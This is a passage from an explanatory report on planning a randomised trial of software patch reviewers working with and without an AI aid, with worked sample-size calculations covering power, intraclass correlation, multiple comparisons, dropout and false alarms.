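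Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with how people adapt to repeated use of AI. Some trials switch the AI on and off from case to case for the same person. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results when using the AI changes how people work without it. They recommend assigning some people to have the AI throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop at different times.

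### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose that reviewers find 60% of the faults without a rule, and that the organisers want to detect a rise to 70%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power). In the standard formula, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The number of independent judgements for each group, or *arm*, is

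*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

Twenty judgements by one reviewer are not independent, however, because a good reviewer tends to do well on all of them. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 for no more alike than those of different people to 1 for identical. With a correlation of 0.1 and 20 judgements each, the organisers have to multiply the total by

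1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9.

That gives about 1,024 judgements per arm. Dividing by 20 and rounding up gives 52 reviewers per arm, or 156 for the three arms.

Giving each reviewer more faulty patches helps less than one might expect.

| Faulty patches per reviewer | Reviewers needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 20 | 52 |
| 40 | 44 |

Going from 20 to 40 patches per reviewer doubles each reviewer's work and saves only eight reviewers per arm. Even with unlimited patches, the trial would need 36 reviewers per arm. A larger set of distinct faults would still be valuable, because results from 20 faults may not hold for other kinds.

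The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the organisers should check it in a small pilot. If it were 0.2, they would need 85 reviewers per arm.

The figure of 52 is also for a single comparison between two arms. Testing all three possible pairs makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by three, which raises the requirement to 69 reviewers per arm. If a fifth of the participants leave before the final skill test, the organisers have to recruit 87 per arm, or 261 in total.

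Detecting a rise in false alarms may take an even larger trial. If each reviewer sees 60 sound patches and the correlation is again 0.1, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% of sound patches takes 79 reviewers per arm, before any correction for multiple comparisons. With only 52 per arm, the organisers could easily detect that a label helps people catch faults but miss the extra false alarms it causes. Before recruiting anyone, they should decide how many more false alarms they would tolerate for each additional fault found.
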